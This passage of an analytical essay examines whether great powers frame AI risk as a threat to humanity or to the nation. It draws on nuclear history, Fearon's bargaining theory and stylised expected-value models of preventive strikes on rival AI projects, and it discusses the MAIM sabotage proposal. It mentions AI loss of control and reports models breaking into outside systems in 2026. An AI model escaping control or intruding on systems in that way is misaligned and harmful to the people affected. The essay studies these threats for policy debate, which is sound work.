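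He attributed the difference to what the great powers did, since nobody else has the means to act for humanity. In each case, the view that humanity was in danger and states had to restrain themselves together competed with the view that the nation was in danger and had to get ahead of its rivals. The claim for humanity succeeded when the great powers agreed on the first view, and failed when they feared each other more than the danger they shared.

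Sears thought three conditions determine whether the case for protecting humanity or the case for protecting the nation prevails: how stable the distribution of power is; which groups in each country influence its leaders, and what those groups want; and what the leaders themselves believe about the threat.

The theory is appealing but has some weaknesses. Macrosecuritization failure is defined partly by an inadequate response, so it leaves humanity in danger by definition. The claim that needs evidence is that national framing causes the failure. The theory also uses great-power agreement to explain why states respond strongly to a global danger, but such a response more or less consists of the great powers agreeing to one.

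The successes are questionable too. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a colleague at Cambridge, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program ever. Most of the four also required the great powers to give up fairly little. Chemical companies were close to having substitutes for the gases that damage the ozone layer. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because a country with a nuclear arsenal had little use for them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suited the five recognized nuclear powers very well because it let them keep their bombs while preventing other countries from getting any. The great powers may have reached these agreements, and used high-minded language about them, because they had little to give up.

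Belfield also suggests adding the control of anti-ballistic missiles to Sears's list of successes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, and the treaty lasted until the Americans withdrew thirty years later. Each government feared that the other's defenses would weaken its own deterrent. The two rivals therefore restrained themselves on grounds of national security, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which national security prevents restraint.

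The position in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) fits these cases better. Lewis-Jones supports the humanity framing, but thinks it will succeed only if states come to see humanity's survival as part of their own national security interest. On this view, the humanity and national framings conflict only some of the time, and advocates need to show each government that it too would lose from the catastrophe.

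### The attempt to control the atom

Sears's clearest example of failure is also the one that writers on AI cite most. During the Second World War, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was built, because he expected an arms race if they didn't. Both refused, and Churchill suspected Bohr of being a security risk.

After Hiroshima, something like Bohr's idea became American policy. A committee under Dean Acheson, with Robert Oppenheimer as its leading technical adviser, reported in March 1946 that inspections alone could never stop countries from using civilian nuclear plants to make weapons. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, which was a larger surrender of sovereignty than most governments have ever considered.

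President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations. Baruch told the delegates on June 14, 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," in the speech that Lewis-Jones uses as his epigraph. The speech was a pure example of a securitizing move, with humanity as the thing to be protected and a world authority as the extraordinary measure.

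Baruch had added demands that any state that broke the rules be punished without fail, and that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto in such cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Every state would first ban the bomb and destroy any it had, and the details of control would follow, with the veto intact.

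Each proposal left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviets to open their country to foreign inspectors and abandon their own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm in return for a promise. The United States also carried out two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll that July, which probably made agreement harder. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions effectively ended the plan, because the Soviets could block it in the Security Council. They tested their own bomb in August 1949.

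The episode supports Sears up to a point. Able and well-placed people argued for protecting humanity and lost to people concerned with their own country's safety. Truman warned Baruch against throwing away America's gun while the rest of the world could still arm. But Stalin had made the Soviet bomb a top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and historians still disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan. If he wouldn't have, the American choice of words made little difference.

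People who favor an agreement on AI point out that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up a weapon it already has, and neither can be sure of winning a race. This is an advantage over 1946, but it is temporary and shrinks if one side thinks it is well ahead. The problem of who stops first would also return, since either one side has to stop before the other or each has to be able to see the other stopping.

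### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons still exist after eighty years. Timing is part of the explanation. In 1945 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened everyone's survival, or called for anything as drastic as world government. Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies, alliances and careers had grown up around the bomb. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control while people still know too little about it to agree that it needs controlling.

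Nuclear weapons also seem to do some good. Many people believe that deterrence makes major wars rarer, although a war that did break out would be far worse. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall describes a bargain in which deterrence gives people alive today "a better chance of dying in bed" but leaves the survivors of an eventual nuclear war to deal with the aftermath. Since the chance of war in any one year is low, each generation can reasonably hope to avoid one, and the next is then tempted to rely on deterrence too. Surveys from the Cold War and since suggest that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. It seems far off, and they don't think they can do anything about it.

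In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov found a related pattern in the debates over atomic energy in the 1940s and over climate between 1987 and 1992. Policymakers who work in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent conditions that no longer seem to require emergency action.

The lock-in argument extends only tentatively to AI. Alignment might be more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last, though many people think the danger ends once developers have aligned a superintelligence. The risk could then look small in any given year and still be large over a century. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except that the top one explodes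 and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

The first half of the argument fits AI very well, because the experts and the president disagree about the danger while the industry grows. Lock-in could be even stronger than it was for the bomb, because AI earns money and a bomb in a silo doesn't. The second half fits less well, because it depends on the danger being remote enough for each generation to leave to the next. Researchers such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic don't think it is remote at all.

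### From humanity to America

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that greatly influenced how people in Washington and San Francisco talk about AI. He predicted superintelligence by about the end of the decade and expected the American government to take charge of building it, in an effort he called "the Project." His position, which he called "AGI realism," has three tenets: superintelligence affects national security, the United States must stay ahead, and it must not botch the job.

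In Aschenbrenner's essay, the threat is mainly another country that has advanced AI, whereas most statements made on behalf of humanity treat the AI itself as the threat. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential," only one clearly refers to the danger that AI itself poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." He said he lay awake at night worrying that China or another adversary might steal an automated AI researcher just before progress became explosive.

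Word counts are a crude measure, here as in the studies of official language, and these make Aschenbrenner sound more narrowly nationalist than he was. He devoted a long chapter to keeping superhuman systems under control. He also wanted to protect the free world, and presumably thought everyone would be better off if it won. Buzan and Wæver would recognize this kind of universalism from the Cold War, when it was often hard to distinguish from defending the United States.

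He also argued that researchers could solve alignment if they had enough time at the critical moment. A country with a lead of one or two years could take an extra six months for safety work and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead could not. If he is right, protecting America's lead is a way of protecting humanity, and the choice between the nation and humanity is partly an illusion.

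His critics in the AI safety community answered that this is the same story Sears found behind past failures. They also accused him of helping to create the race he called inevitable. Their better point is that a lead is useful only if the people who hold it are willing to give up some of it. American officials worried about a "missile gap" in the late 1950s, when the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but when it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had no bomb, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience. To use its lead, a government that had told itself for years that second place meant destruction would have to desecuritize the issue just when that would be hardest.

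The critics also argued that superintelligence would be so expensive that the money could be raised only in a national emergency, and that without one a pause might come easily. This argument is weaker now that private companies have found the money without any such Project.

Many people who worry about AI read these criticisms and still leaned toward Aschenbrenner's view. Some thought he had overstated his case but was more likely right than not. Others had given up on the alternatives because they saw too much political opposition to any sensible measure, and thought only national security officials could make a Republican administration listen. A more skeptical reply was that military and commercial incentives would turn AI into a security issue whatever anybody wrote.

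*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) explains why the national framing tempted AI companies. The leading companies had once promised benefits for all of humanity and warned of risks to everyone, but over about two years they increasingly described AI as a contest between nations. Werner thinks rivalry with China was almost the only theme that could still win money and support from both American parties, and she cites an op-ed in which Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for huge public-private investment in infrastructure. She believes AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, but she objects to this rhetoric because Chinese leaders hear it too. If they believe that the loser of the race will be permanently subordinate, they have strong reasons to speed up, steal what they can't build, or try to stop the race by other means.

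By 2026 some of the companies' leaders were again talking about everyone's safety, but failure still looks likely under Sears's three conditions. The balance of power between the United States and China is shifting, and both governments expect AI to shift it further. The best-connected people in the American debate own or run companies that compete with Chinese ones. Trump has accepted that China is a rival but rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same tension between nation and humanity in American rhetoric from before he returned to office.

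The national framing is still not the only realistic option. California's incident reports and Europe's code of practice came about through ordinary politics, without anyone declaring an emergency for the nation or for humanity. These measures are modest, perhaps too modest, but they weaken the claim that nothing gets done about AI safety unless it is tied to competition with China.

### Speaking for humanity as a license for force

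*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) gives reasons to distrust the humanity framing, which has so far looked like the generous choice that governments are too selfish to make. The essay is a sympathetic reply to Sears, and Corry is the scholar who separated threat framing from risk framing.

Hobson and Corry start with the word "humanity," which people have often used, along with "civilization," to exclude those they called savages by grouping them with nature. Even when the word includes everyone, it can hide that some people create extreme dangers and others are more exposed to them. Whoever speaks for humanity therefore has to decide what it needs and who gets to provide it, and in practice the speaker is likely to be a powerful state or a small security elite. Hobson and Corry fear that emergency measures would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity."

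They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat such as an army ends if the army retreats, but risks are conditions that might lead to harm, and there are always more of them. If governments apply emergency powers to every condition that could lead to extinction, there is no obvious place to stop.

Their main example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He supposed that some future invention might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilization, and asked what could prevent them. His answer amounts to surveillance of the whole planet and policing that acts before anyone has done harm. Hobson and Corry see this as the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical faith in security leads. That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who wrote about what such an invention would require if it existed and discussed the dangers of the remedy. But a government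 that believed such an invention was coming could use his argument to justify drastic prevention.

Finally, Hobson and Corry doubt that the habits of national security, with its enemies and exceptions, can simply be extended to the whole planet. They invoke Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Schmitt also warned that a state fighting in humanity's name can treat its enemy as an outlaw from humanity, and so fight without limits. He later joined the Nazi party, which is a reason to be careful about his motives but doesn't refute his warning.

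Sears shared some of these concerns. Belfield quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitting that his own work glossed over differences between people.

Governments targeted by claims made in humanity's name have long questioned who may speak for everyone. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, China, which had not yet tested a bomb, called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve their monopoly. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* describes how the People's Republic has also aligned itself with claims made for humanity, civilization or nature, including those about nuclear weapons and the climate. Beijing's complaint in September 2026 that Dario Amodei's proposals were a Cold War script is part of this older argument.

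### Does the humanity framing restrain anyone?

Hobson and Corry's essay is short and mostly conceptual. They don't cite a war fought to prevent human extinction, and there may not have been one. Still, the nuclear cases offer some evidence for both sides.

Nuclear winter is probably the best case for restraint. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests worldwide, so even a successful first strike might starve the country that launched it. Gorbachev later said that this research had strongly encouraged disarmament. He also had economic reasons to disarm, but the finding gave both governments the same reason to hold back without blaming either of them.

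The best evidence on the other side comes from Bertrand Russell. After 1945 he feared for civilization and saw international control of atomic energy as the way to save it, so for a few years he argued that the Western powers should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to accept such control. He disliked both war and American power, but he thought the alternative was worse for mankind. Baruch's plan contained a milder form of the same idea, since no great power could have vetoed its punishments, and punishing a great power might well have meant war.

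Sears counts preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as one of four partial successes. Most governments have kept their promise not to build a bomb. But strong states have repeatedly attacked or sabotaged the nuclear projects of weaker ones, as in Iraq and Iran, often while claiming to act for the world's safety as well as their own.

In these cases, the humanity framing accompanied restraint when both sides could destroy each other and neither was blamed for the danger. People considered force when one state looked like the obstacle to everyone's safety, especially if it couldn't yet retaliate. Russell dropped the idea of using force after the Soviets had their own bomb. These cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that the size of the protected group matters less than whether someone is blamed. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* makes a similar distinction,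 treating securitization as regressive when it revolves around a threatening "Other" and the defense of "our" territory.

The choice of what is to be protected affects how much force people think they can justify. A president who wants to protect the United States has to count American deaths, and a war that destroyed American cities would defeat its purpose. If he believes that all of humanity will otherwise die, almost any smaller loss can seem acceptable, including the loss of those cities. To be consistent in protecting humanity, he would also have to count Chinese deaths and the risk that a nuclear war might itself end civilization, though he might not do so under pressure.

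Someone who says "China's laboratories are endangering the human race" is speaking on behalf of humanity but still treating China as an enemy. The claim could also attract allies who would never join a war for American supremacy. A president who believed it would have moved beyond Aschenbrenner's national framing but would be no less likely to attack.

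## How fear of a rival's accident becomes a reason to attack

A president who believes that a Chinese laboratory could lose control of its AI and kill everyone has a motive to attack it. Whether he also has a good reason depends on several further questions, and most of them have little to do with how dangerous AI is. An adviser who wanted to persuade him would need to establish five claims:

1. An AI system that escapes control anywhere threatens people everywhere.
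2. The rival's project may lose control of such a system.
3. The rival will not stop of its own accord.
4. An attack would make the accident less likely.
5. Waiting would be worse than attacking now.

### Which claims a warning supports

Expert warnings support the claim that uncontrolled AI threatens everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control a "public cost" because it would harm both the country that built the system and its rival. Only very severe events would harm both, and even a danger that crosses borders doesn't by itself justify force. Fallout from Chernobyl drifted over much of Europe in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept running reactors of the same type, but its neighbors didn't bomb them.

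Warnings about loss of control apply to every advanced AI project, including those in the president's own country, so they also support the claim that the rival may lose control of its project. To single out the rival, the adviser needs evidence that its developers are more careless. Most of the public evidence concerns American companies, whose models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. We can only guess whether Chinese laboratories have had similar, undisclosed incidents.

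The evidence on whether the rival would stop is mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban on superintelligence, pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba. Wu had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on such a race. Both may be right, because a company's plans are not its government's plans. An adviser who says the rival will never stop should be able to report that someone has asked it to stop and offered to stop too.

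The claim that an attack would help needs evidence from engineers and military planners. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the strategist Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centers, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. Destroying a data center delays a project, but the researchers keep their knowledge and probably copies of their models. If they rebuild in secret and in a hurry, with less testing, the attack will have made an accident more likely.

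Finally, an attack makes sense only if waiting would be worse. It might be if the rival is weeks from disaster or is moving its computers underground, but waiting also leaves time to negotiate and to find out whether the danger is real. Warnings do affect this judgment when they include a date, as Dario Amodei's did in September 2026, because a short deadline makes remedies slower than a missile strike, such as a treaty, look useless.

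The warnings therefore describe the danger but leave most of the practical questions to others. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the 2025 volume, shows where the argument leads when those questions are skipped. If we may assume that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, "the only rational course of action" is to destroy all work on it at once, everywhere, by force if necessary. That would include work in the president's own laboratories. Fearon presents this conclusion as a reason not to make such assumptions.

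A Chinese adviser could make the same five claims about the United States. American companies are ahead and have had the best-documented escapes, and the American president has called the danger a hoax, which suggests that he won't stop. American officials who find the argument for attacking China convincing should probably consider that, on the public evidence, the argument for attacking the United States is somewhat stronger.

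### If the rival succeeds

Most writing on AI and preventive war concerns a different fear, that the rival will keep control of its AI and use it to dominate everyone else. Much of it draws on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which tries to explain why rational governments fight instead of settling. War destroys lives and wealth, so two such governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are quarreling over $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

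Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. One is that governments have secrets about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about them. The other is that they may be unable to commit themselves to a bargain, because no world government will enforce it. He thinks this second problem causes preventive war. A declining state fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack, because the rival will then demand more and nobody can hold it to its earlier promises.

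He also works out when this fear is strong enough. Let *a* be the rising state's chance of winning a war this year and *b* its chance in every later year. Let *k* be what a war would cost the declining state, and δ the weight (between 0 and 1) that it gives to next year compared with this one. Even if the rising state concedes everything this year, the declining state does better to attack whenever

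δb − a > k(1 − δ)²

As an invented example, suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 80 percent, δ is 0.9, and the losses from a war equal one year's value of everything in dispute, so that *k* is 1. The left side is then 0.22 and the right side 0.01, so the condition for attacking is easily met, because one year of generous concessions can't make up for a permanently weaker position.

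In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia could have promised not to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but the promise wouldn't have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break it. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, though it made Berlin more willing to risk one. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces preventive wars and several other kinds of war to a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

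Superintelligence might cause the largest and fastest shift in power in history. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the only country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. No other country could then hold it to any treaty. On this view, a rival's success is intolerable only because the rival can't credibly promise to behave well afterwards. If it could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave others alone, most governments would much prefer that to a nuclear war.

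The remedies are therefore ways to make promises believable. The LessWrong post suggests better lie detection for leaders, and AI systems that refuse to help their own government disempower other nations. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries. Reassuring them looks hard if they are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but much more feasible if they doubt either, as real governments would.

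### If the rival fails

Assurances about a rival's intentions don't help much against an accident. Even if the rival's leader promises to use superintelligence kindly and passes every lie-detector test, the promise offers no protection if nobody can control the system. But neither government wants an accident that kills everyone, which should make this problem easier to solve than the threat of domination.

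Fearon briefly discusses a situation with this structure, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Each side is happy to hold back provided the other does. He finds it "farfetched" that two governments would fail to reach the good outcome if coordination were the only problem, because they could talk.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) treats the decision whether to build superintelligence as a problem of this kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so even rather poor inspections would be good enough. That threshold depends heavily on the 0. If falling behind means subjugation and is worth −100, a state needs to be about 93 percent sure of the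 other's restraint. A race might also look worse than 1, which would lower the figure somewhat, but even a modest fear of domination can make mutual restraint much harder to achieve.

The other obstacle is that the two governments may disagree about the danger. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if two people disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. He allows that people with the same facts can also disagree about complicated questions, because human reasoning is limited. AI looks like such a question, since Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Vice President Vance presumably both know about the escapes of summer 2026 and still disagree completely about the danger of extinction.

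Secrecy adds to the difficulty, since a satellite can photograph a data center but can't show what is running inside it. Even if Washington and Beijing shared all their information, they might still disagree about what AI could do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the question of whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do. It probably would have worked much less well. Leaders could judge nuclear weapons by what had happened to Hiroshima, but they have no such example of a superintelligence escaping.

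In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states equally. The model measures that harm relative to the value of winning safely. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Under the model's formulas, a mutual pause is then stable once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced, and most people would put extinction well above that.

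So if both governments accepted the warnings, both would stop, and neither would have a reason to attack. But the model assumes that both face the same cost, and Roussel and colleagues list its omission of differing beliefs as a limitation. Suppose one government puts the cost at 20 and the other at 1. The worried government stops and the unworried one carries on. The model doesn't include attack as an option, but a real government in the worried one's position would have the strongest motive to attack, because it would be sure that its rival was about to kill everyone by mistake and would have failed to persuade the rival of this.

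### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much each part of the argument matters. An attack pays if

s·p·L > C + q·W

On the left, *p* is the chance that the rival loses control, *L* is the loss if it does, and *s* is the share of the risk that the attack removes. On the right, *C* is the direct loss from attacking, *q* is the chance that the attack leads to a major war, and *W* is the loss from that war. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The starting values are *p* = 10 percent, *s* = 30 percent, *L* = 100, *C* = 1, *q* = 5 percent and *W* = 60.

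| | Benefit of attacking | Cost of attacking | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 3 | 4 | No |
| L raised to 1,000 | 30 | 4 | Yes |
| L and W both raised to 1,000 | 30 | 51 | No |

At first the attack isn't quite worth it. Then an expert convinces the president that losing control would mean extinction rather than a disaster, and he raises *L* to 1,000. He has learned nothing new about the rival, the attack or the war that might follow, but the attack now looks well worth it. Under the "one-percent doctrine" of the Bush years, a tiny chance of nuclear terrorism seemed to justify drastic action in much the same way.

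A president who considers the worst possible accident should also consider the worst possible war. If a war between nuclear powers could end civilization, *W* should be 1,000 too, and the attack looks worse than it did at the start. When both losses are equally large, their size hardly affects the decision, and the attack is justified only if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than it raises the chance of war. In this example it lowers the chance of losing control by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of war by 5, so it isn't justified, however bad extinction would be.

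A serious objection is that the losses aren't equal, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and extinction wouldn't. With *L* at 1,000, the attack reduces the expected loss as long as *W* is below 580, and people who care a great deal about future generations might well put *W* lower than that. But the result also depends heavily on how well the attack works. If it removes only 15 percent of the risk instead of 30, the limit for *W* falls to 280.

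The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, because it compares attacking now only with never attacking. Suppose the estimated chance of losing control is still 10 percent, but evidence next year will either raise it to 50 percent or lower it to zero, and an attack at that point would remove only 20 percent of the risk. With *L* and *W* both at 1,000, attacking today loses 21 on balance, while waiting and attacking only if the estimate rises to 50 percent gains about 10. This calculation omits the chance that the accident happens during the wait, which someone who thinks the deadline is very close would consider decisive.

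### What a war would cost

Fearon's 2025 chapter gives the best reasons for keeping *q* and *W* high. He argues that advanced AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the victim could still smuggle bombs in. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

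Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions. Each side in a crisis bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue may outbid a stronger opponent. An American missile strike on Chinese data centers would start such an auction over property in China, which the Chinese government would probably care about a great deal.

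Fearon's argument also weakens the fear of domination, because a rival with much better AI still couldn't safely invade a country that has a secure nuclear arsenal. It doesn't reduce the fear of an accident, because missiles can't deter an AI system that has no cities to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. He also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since it is assumed to be something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine.

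Rendall and colleagues agree with him that a preventive war is unlikely for now. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity." Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and this complacency makes war less likely but leaves everyone more exposed to an accident. But President Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think another leader might do the same to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

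These arguments count mainly against open force. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would be very cheap, and that a government has little reason not to try a cheap attack even if it will probably fail. Suppose a covert cyberattack removes only 1 percent of the risk, costs 0.01 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war. With *L* back at 100 and *W* at 60, the expected benefit is 0.1 and the expected cost is 0.07, so the attack is worthwhile. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. Even so, the victim might not regard them as small.

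### When both countries have a project

So far the calculation has ignored the attacker's own AI. Suppose each country has a project with a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one project loses control is 19 percent. An attack that removes 30 percent of the rival's risk lowers this to 16.3 percent. The attacker could instead lower it to 10 percent, without starting a war, by halting its own project.

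A government that is worried mainly about an accident should start by reducing the risk from its own laboratories. If it attacks its rival while those laboratories continue their work, it is reasonable to suspect that its main worry is something else.

The result changes if a government trusts its own engineers much more than the rival's. Suppose it puts its own risk at 2 percent and the rival's at 30 percent. The combined risk is then about 31 percent. An attack lowers it to 23 percent, while halting its own AI work barely lowers it. Most governments probably think their own people are more careful. This may be the most dangerous belief in the argument, because it is flattering and hard to check.

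The risks may not be independent either. Developers in both countries use similar methods, so if those methods can't control a superintelligence, both projects will probably fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where either both go wrong or neither does, the combined risk is 10 percent. Bombing the rival's project or halting one's own leaves it at 10 percent. Only stopping both would reduce the risk, and it is much easier to imagine the two governments agreeing to that than one of them achieving it by force.

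The largest omission is the fear of domination. A government that halts its own project may let its rival build superintelligence first, and Katzke and Futerman show how this fear can lead even a government that takes extinction seriously to keep building. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds. The physicist Arthur Compton made the opposite judgment when he considered the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." Few governments would agree with him, but an agreement with China could lower the 20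 percent risk in the example.

### Why the case for racing undermines itself

Katzke and Futerman think racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even on the racers' own assumptions. People who favor a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control would be stronger than every army in the world, including that of the country that built it. The advantage would also have to arrive very suddenly, or other countries would catch up or intervene. But such sudden progress would leave researchers too little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would leave them even less. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might have enough power to end American democracy.

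The same assumptions give the rival a reason to attack. If it understands the stakes, it may decide to strike before the project succeeds, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited missile strike that it hopes won't escalate. Katzke and Futerman call such a strike preemptive, but it would normally be called preventive. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of being attacked. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it isn't racing and there is nobody to beat. The project might stay secret, but that is implausible when it needs huge data centers. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

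This seems right as a reply to people who hold both assumptions. It has less force against Amodei, who wants only a modest lead, and almost none against companies that race for money, whatever they believe about military power. Katzke and Futerman's hope for cooperation also depends on well-informed governments, and a government that thinks the danger is a hoax won't give up much to avoid it.

A government that bombs a rival's AI project because such projects endanger the world, and then continues its own, gives the rival a grievance and the same justification for striking back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on this shared vulnerability, which they hope can keep the peace.

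## Proposals to sabotage or attack dangerous AI projects

Two groups of researchers have proposed strategies that include force against AI projects. One wants the great powers to threaten to sabotage any AI project that comes close to achieving dominance, to deter each other from seeking it. The other wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and would have a coalition bomb a country that tried to build it anyway. Both groups warn about loss of control, but only the case for a ban depends on that risk.

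### Two reasons for sabotage

The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) combined two concerns that American officials had mostly kept separate, extinction caused by AI and competition with China. It came from three people with ties to both sides of the American debate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote at length about competition with China. Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

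Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that if a state builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state's survival is at risk. If the state keeps control, it can dominate the others. Either way, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to realize this themselves, and hope that fear of sabotage will then deter any of them from trying to pull far ahead.

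The argument rests mostly on the fear of domination. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article that accompanied the proposal in March 2025, describes a scenario in which Beijing is about to build a superintelligence. The United States would then face an existential threat "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control over what it was building." The argument therefore works even if an accident is impossible. Without the fear of domination, a government would have as much reason to halt its own project as its rival's. The article also calls for the United States to stay ahead and make more of its own chips.

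In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered the proposal's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They too wrote mainly about domination, through "superweapons" and the possible end of nuclear deterrence, and discussed loss of control only briefly. They pointed out that loss of control, unlike domination, would give even a country's allies cause for alarm. Britain has much less reason than China to fear American supremacy, but an accident in an American AI project could kill British people as easily as Chinese people.

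### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and Khoja see the main danger in an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their own successors. During this period, a small lead could become insurmountable within months, and people would be least able to notice if something went wrong.

As a rival approached that point, other states would climb an escalation ladder. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, move to overt cyberattacks and then strikes on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. At each step, they would signal how worried they were and give the rival a chance to back down.

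To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and Khoja also say governments should discuss where their red lines are, explain how they would escalate, and accept inspections and other ways of verifying what their rivals are doing. They add that governments should avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that others see it as a drastic escalation.

That last condition would require a government to leave its most valuable project open to enemy attack. The 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses is a precedent, because it deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable. But a laboratory that a foreign government can break into is probably also easier for criminals to break into, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

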